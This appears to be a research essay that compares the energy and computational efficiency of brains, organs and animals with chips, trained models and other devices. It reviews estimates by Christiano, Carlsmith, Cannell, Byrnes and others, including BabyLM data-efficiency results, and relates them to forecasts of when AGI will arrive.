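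The figure could also be much too high. Carlsmith illustrated this by applying a similar method to a V100 chip. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors that switch about 10^9 times a second, so someone who didn't understand it might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times fewer. If the brain uses large groups of neurons to represent a single quantity, as in some models, counting every synapse may be a similar mistake.

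Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures more convincing overall. But he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than neuroscientists in general.

### The V100 calculation

Christiano credited the V100 with 50 trillion FLOP/s at 300 watts, and the brain with 1,000 trillion (10^15) at 20 watts:

V100: 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s ÷ 300 W = 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule

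Brain: 10^15 FLOP/s ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

By this estimate, the brain is 300 times as efficient, a gap of 2.5 OOM. Christiano thought this was too large by about a factor of ten. He counted a factor of 4 for precision, because the V100 calculates with 16-bit numbers and 8 bits would probably be enough for what the brain does. He also thought the chip moves more data per FLOP than a simulated brain would need, so designers could fit in nearly ten times as much arithmetic. Finally, he considered 10^15 FLOP/s an aggressive figure for the brain and thought the true figure was between 10^14 and 10^15.

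He didn't show how these corrections combine to give a factor of ten. Their largest values multiply to almost 400, which would eliminate the gap. His final estimate of 1 to 2 orders of magnitude is a reasonable judgement about how much of each correction to accept, but it doesn't follow from the figures he gives.

His figure for the V100 is also half the 10^14 FLOP/s that Carlsmith gives for its top speed. He may have chosen the lower figure because programs rarely reach a chip's top speed. Using the higher figure would reduce the uncorrected gap to 2.2 OOM.

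### The same calculation for a 2025 server

Nvidia's DGX B200 is a server with eight B200 chips, the company's main AI chip of 2025. Nvidia rates the server at 36 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. It also advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when half the numbers in part of the calculation are zeros. The server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts. The chips account for about 8 kilowatts of this, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, networking, fans and other parts.

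At 8 bits, that is 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, one-twentieth of the brain's 5 × 10^13, or a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Subtracting Christiano's correction for precision from this gap would be misleading, because the 8-bit rating already includes it.

The table below shows the gap for different estimates of the brain's FLOP/s, without any of Christiano's corrections.

| Brain's FLOP/s | V100, Christiano's figures | DGX B200 at 16 bits | DGX B200 at 8 bits |
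|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 0.5 OOM worse | 0.4 OOM better | 0.7 OOM better |
| 10^14 | 1.5 OOM worse | 0.6 OOM worse | 0.3 OOM worse |
| 10^15 | 2.5 OOM worse | 1.6 OOM worse | 1.3 OOM worse |
| 10^17 | 4.5 OOM worse | 3.6 OOM worse | 3.3 OOM worse |

Moving from the top to the bottom of Carlsmith's range changes the result by four orders of magnitude, while eight years of chip progress changed it by about one.

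Google's figures for Ironwood, its 2025 AI chip, give a similar result. A full installation of 9,216 chips performs 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 8 bits on nearly 10 megawatts. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would be 12 times as efficient. If programs reached only 40% of a machine's rated speed, any of these gaps would grow by about 0.4 OOM, unless the machine uses less power below full speed.

The energy efficiency of chips seems to be improving more slowly than it did before the V100. Christiano estimated that it had risen by about 1 OOM every five years since 2000. A B200 performs 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits on 1,000 watts. This is about seven times as many FLOP per joule as a V100 at its top speed, a gain of roughly 0.8 OOM in eight years.

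### What it costs to build a brain's worth of chips

Christiano guessed from nutrition data for animal brains that brain tissue is about 10% protein and 10% fat, or 1.3 kilocalories per gram. A 1.4-kilogram brain then contains about 1,800 kilocalories, roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. By his figures, matching its 10^15 FLOP/s takes twenty V100s, and he guessed that each costs $3,000 to manufacture:

20 × $3,000 ÷ $0.05 per kWh = 1,200,000 kWh

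The ratio is 600,000, or 5.8 OOM. Christiano thought this was an overstatement by about 1 OOM but didn't explain why. His $3,000 figure already excluded much of what buyers pay. Carlsmith gives a price of about $10,000, which would make the gap 6.3 OOM. But energy is only a small part of the cost of making a chip. For solar panels, converting the price into energy overstated the energy used in manufacture about tenfold. A similar error here would reduce the gap from 5.8 to 4.8 OOM, close to Christiano's corrected figure of 5.

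The brain's lead holds despite the uncertainty about how much computation it does. If 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, a fifth of a V100 would match the brain, but the brain would still be 3.8 OOM cheaper to build. Newer chips don't close the gap. If a DGX B200 costs about $500,000, then 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits costs about $14,000, which buys 280,000 kilowatt-hours and leaves a gap of 5.1 OOM.

The 2 kilowatt-hour figure leaves out the energy the brain uses while a person grows up. Twenty years at 20 watts comes to 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which would cut Christiano's uncorrected gap to 2.5 OOM. But a comparison that includes childhood should also include the energy used for training, because a new chip can't do a person's work either until somebody has trained a program to run on it.

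### Cannell's case that the brain is near its physical limits

These gaps show how chips compare with brains, but not how much either could improve. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a machine of its size and type. If he is right, conventional chips may never be much more energy-efficient than brains, and the first AGI will probably arrive only when chips are close to their limits.

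Cannell's argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. The usual minimum applies only to a switch that gives the wrong result half the time, so he uses higher figures: 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable switch and 1 for a reliable one. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. He then treats a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long, each of which uses at least this much energy for every bit it carries. The model roughly predicts how much energy the wires in real chips use. For all the brain's wiring, it gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt.

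Synapses need energy too. Cannell thinks each one does something like multiply two numbers, with the more precise synapses accurate to about 8 bits. A synapse represents a number by how many charged particles cross it. Random variation in that count limits its precision, and he calculates that 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles:

100,000 × 0.1 eV = 10,000 eV = 1.6 × 10^-15 joules per operation

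At 10^14 operations a second, that comes to 0.16 watts. Cannell's range for all the synapses is 0.1 to 1 watt, and adding the wiring brings the minimum to 0.2 to 2 watts. He puts the brain's actual use at about 10 watts, which is 0.7 to 1.7 orders of magnitude above the minimum.

Cannell also thinks comparing FLOP/s makes current chips look better than they are, because a brain-sized program needs far more memory than one chip has. He estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. A DGX B200 performs enough FLOP/s for 36 brains, but its 1.44 terabytes of fast memory can hold only about a ninetieth of one. Cannell estimates that fetching the strengths of all the brain's connections 100 times a second would take a chip 300 kilowatts, 15,000 times the power the brain uses.

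This seems to contradict Christiano, who thought chips had more capacity for moving data than they needed. But both can be right if many copies of the program run at once, because the chips then fetch each connection strength once and use it for every copy. Cannell estimates that about 1,000 chips could run 1,000 copies at 1 kilowatt or less per copy. One kilowatt is 50 times the brain's 20 watts, a gap of 1.7 OOM. Running only one copy would widen the gap to more than 4 OOM.

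### Objections to Cannell

Yudkowsky claimed that the brain is about 6 orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Carlsmith's numbers give the same figure, since an ideal computer could perform about 10^21 8-bit FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts and the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15. Yudkowsky couldn't see how a brain that moves thousands of molecules and ions for each signal could be within 1 order of magnitude of the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse needs that many because it performs a precise multiplication, while a simple switch only has to distinguish on from off.

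Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how precise synapses are. In Cannell's model, each extra bit of precision requires about four times as many particles, so a 5-bit synapse needs about 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one. He cites measurements that average about 5 bits, and Carlsmith cites estimates as low as a quarter of a bit. Cannell answers that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, so the total would fall much less than these averages suggest. But if few synapses need 8 bits, the brain is further from the limit than he claims.

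*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes his claim that erasing a bit reliably takes much more energy than the usual minimum. He assumes 1 electronvolt for a reliable switch, about 50 times that minimum, and his higher figure for wiring depends heavily on this assumption. A commenter who works on nanoelectronics objected instead that wires lose energy through electrical resistance, which Landauer's principle doesn't cover. If so, dividing the wire into one-nanometre pieces is arbitrary, and the model's agreement with real wires doesn't prove that better wires are impossible.

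David Wolpert, a physicist Carlsmith interviewed, also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits. His reason is that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its signals (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could in principle get around Landauer's limit. Cannell left them out because nobody knows how to build a practical one. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* accepts that restriction and says objections to his claims that rely on reversible computing are much weaker.

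Some of the dispute disappears once both sides specify which machines they are comparing with the brain. The brain could be within one order of magnitude of the best machine that has its wiring and multiplies numbers the way synapses do, and still be six orders of magnitude from the best machine that physics allows. Cannell's limit, which applies only to the first kind of machine, is more relevant to the next few generations of chips, but his critics argue with good reason that he hasn't shown exactly where that limit is.

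### Hoogland's case that brains aren't much more efficient

Jesse Hoogland argued on LessWrong that brains have no great advantage over computers once a comparison includes how each gets its energy. He first compared Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts, with a person whose normal diet supplies about 100 watts, a figure that covers the whole body, not just the brain. He found that the computer used almost 500 times as much energy per FLOP, though his inputs give a figure closer to 700.

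He then pointed out that a computer can run almost directly on solar power, while people depend on crops. By his estimate, even a vegan who grows all their own food captures sunlight 2 to 3 OOM less efficiently than an average solar device, which cancels most or all of the computer's disadvantage. This correction looks too large. Solar panels are at least 20 times (1.3 OOM) more efficient than a typical crop, and the parts of the plant that people can't eat might add another 0.3 OOM or so. Meat and food processing would widen the difference, but Hoogland's estimate excludes them.

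One commenter objected that it is unfair to count the gut's inefficiency against the brain, since a solar panel's inefficiency isn't counted against a chip. The food supply is relevant to how much energy it takes to feed a worker, but not to how efficiently neurons compute. Counting the body's power use is easier to defend, because the figure for a DGX B200 includes its fans and power supplies. Compared with a 100-watt body, the server is only 4 times less efficient at 8-bit precision, a gap of 0.6 OOM.

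Hoogland also cited early neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, as about 10,000 times more efficient than neurons. Cannell found that the best similar analogue chips roughly matched his estimate of the brain's efficiency, but only at precisions below 4 bits. Results for small circuits may not apply to a brain-sized machine, where moving data takes much of the energy.

Finally, Hoogland compared training a program with evolving a brain. He estimated that evolution used 10^38 to 10^44 FLOP to produce social insects such as bees, while training GPT-3 took about 10^23.5 FLOP. He thought GPT-3 needed about as much compute to run as a bee's brain. Commenters replied that a fairer comparison is with what one brain does while it learns. A human brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, about three times as many as GPT-3's training took, so nearly all of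 the gap comes from counting evolution.

### Why FLOP per joule leaves out software

FLOP per joule measures only hardware efficiency, which better software wouldn't change. Cannell notes that his article doesn't directly address software efficiency either.

Christiano's row for chips is therefore not quite comparable with his rows for kidneys and hearts. A dialysis machine's 170 watts is the power used for the whole job of cleaning blood, whereas a chip's FLOP are only an input to thinking. Christiano's calculation in effect assumes that a program needs as many FLOP as Carlsmith estimates for the brain. If early AGI software needs ten times as many, a gap of 1.3 OOM in hardware becomes a gap of 2.3 OOM in energy for the same thinking. If it needs a tenth as many, the gap shrinks to 0.3 OOM.

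## Brains against trained models, per unit of computation

The most direct way to measure software efficiency is to give a brain and a trained model the same task and compare the FLOP each uses. On narrow tasks, models seem to need about as many FLOP as brains, or fewer. But they need far more data to learn. A leading language model is trained on at least 20,000 times as many words as a child hears by the age of five.

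### Bees and an image classifier

Cotra claimed that image-recognition programs are about as good as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of computation. Eleni Shor (2021), in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, tested this claim during an internship at Open Philanthropy. Shor used few-shot image classification, the task of sorting new pictures into categories after seeing only a few examples of each. Shor chose it partly because a transformative AI could learn many jobs this way and because both biologists and computer scientists had already studied it.

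The choice of task can decide the result. A computer can add two six-digit numbers with one FLOP, while a person takes a couple of seconds, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. This gap is weak evidence about AGI, because evolution hardly selected people for arithmetic. Tasks that animals evolved to do bias the comparison toward the brain, because an animal may be born with much of the knowledge it needs. Shor thought the bee experiments fell somewhere between these extremes.

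Zhang and colleagues published the experiments in 2004. Each bee flew into a maze and passed a sample picture, then faced four more pictures: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. A tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days of training, each bee collected about 80 rewards for choosing the picture identical to the sample. The researchers then switched to new pictures, where the correct choice was in the same category as the sample but not identical to it. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

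The bees did no better at matching identical pictures, so their eyesight may have held them back more than their ability to learn. Shor estimated that, from where a bee made its choice, each picture covered only about 20 by 20 pixels of its vision.

The program in the comparison came from Lee and colleagues (2019). It sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after seeing one example of each, and gets 72.8% right. Shor estimated that the bees would get about 55% with five categories. Other programs reached about 90% on the same test, but this one was the closest to the bees.

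A bee has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. Carlsmith's method for the human brain then gives about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a bee's. About a third of its neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which do much of the work of vision and learning. Shor guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose:

4 × 10^9 FLOP/s × 5 s = 2 × 10^10 FLOP per choice

Shor estimated that the program uses about 2 × 10^7 FLOP per picture, so the bee uses 1,000 times as many (3 OOM).

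The program's figure is probably too low because Shor scaled it down from a different network, ResNet-18, which shrinks a picture to a sixteenth of its area before most of its layers process it. Lee and colleagues used ResNet-12, which shrinks the picture later and has wider layers. Counting its multiplications and additions layer by layer gives about 10^9 FLOP per picture, which reduces the bee's disadvantage to a factor of 20, or 1.3 OOM.

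Shor also entered the original factor of 1,000 into Cotra's forecasting model, which moved the median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035. Because the estimate was so uncertain, Shor advised moving the date only to 2045.

### A narrow program against a whole animal

A bee can fly, navigate and find food, while the program can only classify pictures. Shor thought this difference was probably the largest source of bias against bees in the comparison, but didn't know how to correct for it.

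In a comment on Shor's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah roughly guessed that the factor of 1,000 should be divided by about 50, which would mean a transformative model needs about 20 times less compute than a human brain. Bees also use their eyesight to detect movement and judge depth, he noted, and he expected them to cope better than the program with unusual pictures, such as stylised ones. He also thought a bee might recognise the right picture 90% of the time but sometimes fly elsewhere because it wanted to do something else. A transformative AI would also be more specialised than a person, but he thought it would still need a fairly broad understanding of the world, so specialisation would save it less compute.

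Another way to correct for the bee's other abilities is to use Carlsmith's assumption that recognising images takes 0.3% to 10% of the human visual cortex. If it takes the same share of a bee's mushroom bodies, the bee spends between 6 × 10^7 and 2 × 10^9 FLOP on each choice. A program that uses 10^9 FLOP could then be anywhere from twice as efficient as the bee to 17 times less efficient. Shah's factor of 50 would put the bee slightly ahead if the uncorrected gap is 20 instead of 1,000.

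Other commenters pointed out that both the bee brain and the program could have done the task with less computation. One said that engineers can cut such a program's compute by at least a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy, for example by using less precise numbers. Another argued that if bees had needed only this one skill to survive, they would probably have evolved to do it with far fewer neurons.

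Bees have a clearer advantage in how much practice they need. The program trained on orders of magnitude more examples of such tasks before it could learn a new category from one picture. The bees had practised only matching identical pictures, but could still match by category. However, they may have been born with some relevant knowledge, which would make their learning look faster than it was.

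### StarCraft and chess

Cotra also compared a honeybee with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft. She judged that the two use about the same amount of computation and seem about equally impressive. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had "no idea what this means", and asked what they were supposed to be impressive at. The two have no task in common, so we can't score both on the same scale and divide by the FLOP each one uses. The comparison may still show that AlphaStar isn't absurdly inefficient, but we can't tell from it whether AlphaStar is ten times more efficient than a bee or ten times less.

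Chess programs can at least be tested directly against people. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes Christiano's remark that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain "very much smaller than an insect brain". Byrnes found this plausible because he thought a modern chess program could be superhuman with fewer than 50 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A bee has 20 times that many synapses, and a person has about two million times that many.

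Christiano thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody knew how much better. He thought a system only as intelligent as a crow might outdo people at science if it were built for science. If so, AGI could need far less computation than the brain for the work that matters most to a forecast. But people once expected chess to require general intelligence, so it is hard to know in advance which tasks a specialised program can do with little computation.

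### Synapses and parameters

A parameter often represents the strength of a connection between two units in a network, which makes it the closest thing in a model to a synapse. GPT-3 has as many parameters (175 billion) as 175 bees have synapses, so people jokingly call it "GPT-175bee". A human brain with 10^14 synapses has about as many as 100,000 bees.

Only part of the brain handles language, and that part may be a fairer comparison for GPT-3 than the whole brain. If the language areas contain a tenth of the brain's synapses, they have 10^13, nearly 60 times GPT-3's parameter count. GPT-3 writes fluently and stores more facts than any one person knows. Some forum commenters therefore argue that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, do 10 to 100 times as much per parameter as the brain does per synapse.

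Others reply that long training accounts for this advantage. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words, while a person hears perhaps half a billion words in a lifetime. A small network trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly, because ability depends mainly on total training computation. AI companies have plenty of text, and every extra parameter costs them money each time someone uses the model, so they have good reason to train small networks for longer. A child can't speed up the supply of words but can grow more synapses fairly easily. On this view, the brain and GPT-3 may be about equally efficient overall, with the brain using more connections and GPT-3 more data.

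Synapses also do less work than parameters. GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token. On Carlsmith's estimate, most synapses carry no spike in the third of a second it takes to say a word. Counting FLOP allows for this difference. GPT-3 performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and an English word is about 1.3 tokens on average:

GPT-3: 2 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 1.3 ≈ 5 × 10^11 FLOP per word

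Language areas: 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 s = 3 × 10^13 FLOP per word

By this estimate, GPT-3 needs 60 times fewer FLOP per word than the brain's language areas, an advantage of 1.8 OOM. The estimate assumes that the whole brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^13 FLOP/s, GPT-3 would have no advantage, and at 10^17 its advantage would be 3.8 OOM.

GPT-3 makes reasoning mistakes that few adults would make, so its words aren't always as good as a person's. Later models reason much better, partly because they often write out many steps before answering, which can greatly increase the compute per answer. Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so outsiders can't reliably repeat this calculation for them.

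### Words heard and words read

*Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate that children hear between two and seven million words a year. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives a higher figure of about 50 million words by the age of five, when several studies suggest that children process grammar much as adults do. Current language models typically train on trillions of words. One trillion is 20,000 times 50 million, a gap of 4.3 OOM, and for ten trillion the gap is 5.3 OOM.

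These models also learn far more facts than a five-year-old knows, so the gap partly reflects how much they have to learn. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from roughly the amount of language a child hears. Entrants train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply text including speech to children, other conversations, children's stories and film subtitles, but entrants can use other text.

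The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Bazin and colleagues compared the best entries from the first three competitions, and GPT-BERT scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and pooling the judgements of 20 people raises the score to 96%.

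Models do much worse on rarer constructions. GPT-2, an older design, scored 65% on a test of such constructions after training on 10 million words, and did little better than chance at recognising correctly formed questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions. Children learn to form questions correctly, so a difference of a few percentage points on BLiMP probably understates children's lead.

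Even the BabyLM models get more exposure than the word limits suggest, because they usually train on the same text several times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new rule that limits total training, counting repeats, to ten times the size of the text, so a model in the larger category can train on a billion words. A child may remember a conversation and learn from it again, but probably doesn't replay everything ten times.

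Charpentier and colleagues also found that models trained on this little text can't reliably learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. They cite earlier research that found the circuits for this skill develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Bees can learn a new task from a few examples, but a language model may need more words than a person hears in a lifetime before it can do something similar.

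Making the training more like a child's experience has helped little. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 got the same BLiMP score when trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as when trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Presenting simpler text first, as parents tend to do, hasn't consistently improved results either. Other entrants trained models on pictures as well as text, or had a larger model correct the smaller model's writing during training. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry that used pictures beat the organisers' own models, and no entry that used a larger model's corrections beat the best text-only entries.

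These results suggest that the gap comes more from how models learn than from the text they are trained on. Bazin and colleagues conclude that infants and language models learn grammar in different ways, without claiming that children are born knowing grammar. Children could instead have a better general method of learning, or learn from a parent's attention and gestures, which transcripts don't record.

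### Buying data efficiency with computation

Extra computation can make up for some of the missing data. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between an entry's training FLOP and its score, even though all entries had the same word limits. The correlation was weaker the following year, after the organisers limited repetition of the training data, and several of the best entries gained from new designs.

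Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With standard methods, making the model larger or repeating the text too often eventually made it worse, because it memorised the text instead of learning general patterns. They prevented this with a penalty on large parameter values, about 30 times stronger than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated that standard training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result their method could reach with unlimited compute.

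The saving in data was larger when a model already trained on some text was trained further on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat standard training on 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold gain. They also trained a single model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. Much of the extra computation can therefore go into training without increasing the computation needed to run the finished model.

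qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving for a model trained from scratch, though no independent group appears to have checked it. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. The usual rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so a standard model for a billion tokens would have about 50 million parameters, 360 times fewer than the ensemble.

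This supports the idea that the brain uses its many synapses to learn from little data. The ensemble had 180 parameters per token of text. A five-year-old who has heard 50 million words has about two million synapses per word, or 200,000 counting only the language areas. But an advantage of 1 OOM in data is small next to a gap of 4 or 5 OOMs, and nobody has shown that adding parameters alone would close the rest of the gap.

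The table below gives the size of the lead on each measure, assuming that the human brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Measure | Brain | Trained model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP to classify a picture | 2 × 10^10 (bee) | 2 × 10^7 to 10^9 (ResNet-12) | Model, by 1.3–3 OOM before allowing for the bee's other abilities |
| Connections used for language | 10^13 | 1.75 × 10^11 (GPT-3) | Model, by 1.8 OOM |
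| FLOP to produce a word | 3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 (GPT-3) | Model, by 1.8 OOM |
| Words needed for training | 5 × 10^7 | 10^12 to 10^13 (current models) | Brain, by 4.3–5.3 OOM |
| BLiMP score after at most 100 million words | About 90% | 86% (GPT-BERT) | Brain, by about 4 percentage points |

### Byrnes's case that a gaming PC is enough

Byrnes argues that AGI will eventually need no more computation than the brain, and that the brain needs less than most people think. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This estimate assumes that developers have spent a few years making the AGI more efficient.

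He doesn't expect engineers to improve much on the brain's methods. He thinks most proposed improvements are either things the brain already does or things that would work less well, and that leaving out irrelevant abilities such as smell would save only about a factor of two. But he doubts that the brain has so much fine-tuned machinery that engineers will take a long time to match it. He thinks a small team could work out the important details by trial and error.

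Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method with lower inputs of at most 10^14 spikes through synapses each second and one FLOP per spike. He thinks much of what a synapse does may amount to simple logic. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s, about what an RTX 4090 can perform.

Byrnes thinks the true requirement could be about 100 times lower, because simulating neurons takes more work than running the brain's algorithm directly on a chip. He compares this with emulating the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. A nearly perfect emulator struggled to keep up on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times as fast, while imperfect but playable ones ran on 25-megahertz PCs. The example shows why exact simulation can be wasteful, but not how wasteful simulating a brain would be, and Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100.

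The AGI also has to fit in the card's memory. Byrnes estimates that a brain learns at most about 100 billion bits, far fewer than one might expect from its 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24.

One critic objected that graphics cards reach their top speed only when nearly every number in a calculation matters, while most possible connections between neurons don't exist. A card that also processed the missing connections would need about 10^17 FLOP/s to imitate a brain. Fetching the strengths of the real connections quickly enough would take about 100 cards. Byrnes answered that an AGI wouldn't need to store every synapse, because the brain has learned much less than its synapses could hold. The critic replied that storing knowledge compactly means that using it takes more computation, because the machine has to process the whole store at every step.

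GPT-3 is some evidence for Byrnes's view, since it stores its information compactly, processes all of it for every token and still seems to need fewer FLOP per word than the brain's language areas. Even if the whole brain runs at only 10^14 FLOP/s, GPT-3's advantage is about sixfold. But this comparison covers only producing words, which is just part of what von Neumann's brain could do.

In early 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 3.5 OOM above Byrnes's figure. Byrnes suspected that some of the difference arose because Metaculus's definition of AGI was easier to meet, so a huge but inefficient language model might qualify without any new ideas.

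His estimate covers only running an AGI. He also points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for language models scaled up to AGI, and says he can't fully explain why. In Cotra's formula, that ratio is the total seconds of experience, so the scaled-up model would need about ten million times as much experience as a person gets. Recent gains in data efficiency, of between 5 and 17 times, would close about one of the seven orders of magnitude.

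## Whether one gap holds across fields

Engineered devices range from about 2 orders of magnitude better than their natural counterparts to more than 5 orders of magnitude worse. This range depends more on the measure used than on the organ or animal compared, so the table below sorts the recalculated comparisons by measure. The build costs in the table are device prices converted into energy, following Christiano's method.

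| Measure | Device and natural counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion efficiency | Solar panel, crop | 0.8–1.3 OOM better |
| Energy used in operation | Electric car, animal of the same weight | 0.1–0.5 OOM better |
| Energy used in operation | Artificial heart, heart | 0.3 OOM better to 0.4 worse |
| Energy used in operation | Large aircraft, albatross | 0.2 OOM better to 0.6 worse |
| Energy used in operation | Legged robot, animal of the same size | 0.5–1 OOM worse |
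| Energy used in operation | Dialysis machine, kidneys | 1.5–2.3 OOM worse |
| Performance for a given power | Camera of 2003–2008, eye | 2–5 OOM worse |
| FLOP per joule | Server of 2025, brain | 1.3 OOM worse (0.7 better to 3.3 worse) |
| Payback period | Solar panel, fastest water plant | 2.5 OOM worse |
| Payback period | Fuel plants, liver | 1.5–3.2 OOM worse |
| Build cost | Solar panel, leaf | 4.2–4.6 OOM worse |
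| Build cost | Heart pump, heart | 4.6 OOM worse |
| Build cost | Phone camera, eye | 4.8 OOM worse |
| Build cost | Dialysis machine, kidney | 5 OOM worse |
| Build cost | Chips, brain | 5.1–5.8 OOM worse |
| Performance per FLOP | Image classifier, bee | 3 OOM better to 1.2 worse |
| Performance per FLOP | GPT-3, language areas of the brain | 1.8 OOM better |

Five fields have figures for both operation and building, if we count a solar panel's conversion of sunlight as its operation. Using central figures, the five devices are on average about 1 OOM worse than nature in operation and 4.8 OOM worse in build cost, a difference of 3.8 OOM. The gap varies less between fields. If we average the two figures within each field, it ranges from 1.7 OOM for solar panels to 3.9 OOM for cameras, a difference of 2.2 OOM.

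Among devices in operation, cameras now fit Christiano's typical gap of 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. Dialysis machines also fit it if they have to match healthy kidneys. Cars, artificial hearts, aircraft and legged robots are all within one order of magnitude of nature.

### The gap in build cost

Build cost is the one measure on which the gap looks roughly constant, since all five devices fall between 4.2 and 5.8 OOM. (The camera's figure leaves out an extra 1 OOM that Christiano added because it has fewer pixels than the eye.)

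Some of this agreement comes from the method, which gives every kind of tissue a similar energy content, between 1.5 and 5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. The gap then depends mostly on what the device costs per kilogram of organ it replaces, which is about $3,000 for the heart pump, $7,000 for the dialysis machine and $10,000 to $43,000 for the chips. All of these are intricate products that took a lot of research to develop, so it isn't very surprising that their prices per kilogram are within a factor of about 15 of each other.

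The gap also has different causes in different devices. In his notes, Christiano estimates that making a kilogram of material takes about 1 kilowatt-hour for simple materials or the body's tissues, and about 20 for aluminium or PVC. Solar panels are expensive to build mainly because they are heavy. A panel weighs 230 to 580 times as much as the same area of leaf, which accounts for 2.4 to 2.8 OOM. The other 1.8 OOM comes from the price of a kilogram of panel, which would buy about 70 times the energy in a kilogram of dry leaf. A chip contains very little material, and nearly all its cost comes from giving that material an intricate structure. Christiano thought animal bodies were extremely efficient at building complex structures from the size of a cell upwards, while people had managed to do so cheaply in only a few fields.

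### How search effort could produce a common gap

If the gap is similar across fields, a common cause could explain it. Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who adjusted Shor's bee comparison, outlined one in a comment under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a post from December 2025. Evolution and engineering both search through possible designs, though in very different ways. If both are still far from the best possible design, the share of possible designs each has effectively covered might be enough to describe how well it has searched. In any field with enough possible designs, the gap would then depend mainly on how much more evolution has covered than engineers have, and hardly on whether the designs were for kidneys or wings.

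Shah gave no formula, but a simple model shows what the theory needs. Suppose the share of designs that perform better than some level x is proportional to 1/x^a, where a is larger in fields where very good designs are rarer. The best of N designs then performs at a level of about N^(1/a), which gives:

gap in OOM = (OOM by which nature has tried more designs) ÷ a

If evolution has tried a billion times as many designs as engineers (9 OOM) and a is 3, nature leads by 3 OOM. In a field where a is 9, the same difference in effort gives a lead of only 1 OOM. The gap can be the same in every field only if very good designs are about equally rare in each, or if differences in effort happen to offset differences in rarity, and nobody has measured either.

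Shah's theory applies only while both searches are far from the optimum, and some of the comparisons don't meet this condition. The natural heart uses about 10 watts to deliver 1.3 watts of pumping power. No pump can use less than 1.3 watts for the same work, so engineers can beat the heart by at most 0.9 OOM. A solar panel that converts 25% of sunlight can improve by at most a factor of four. The gaps for hearts and aircraft are probably small because physical limits allow little improvement, however much effort went into the search.

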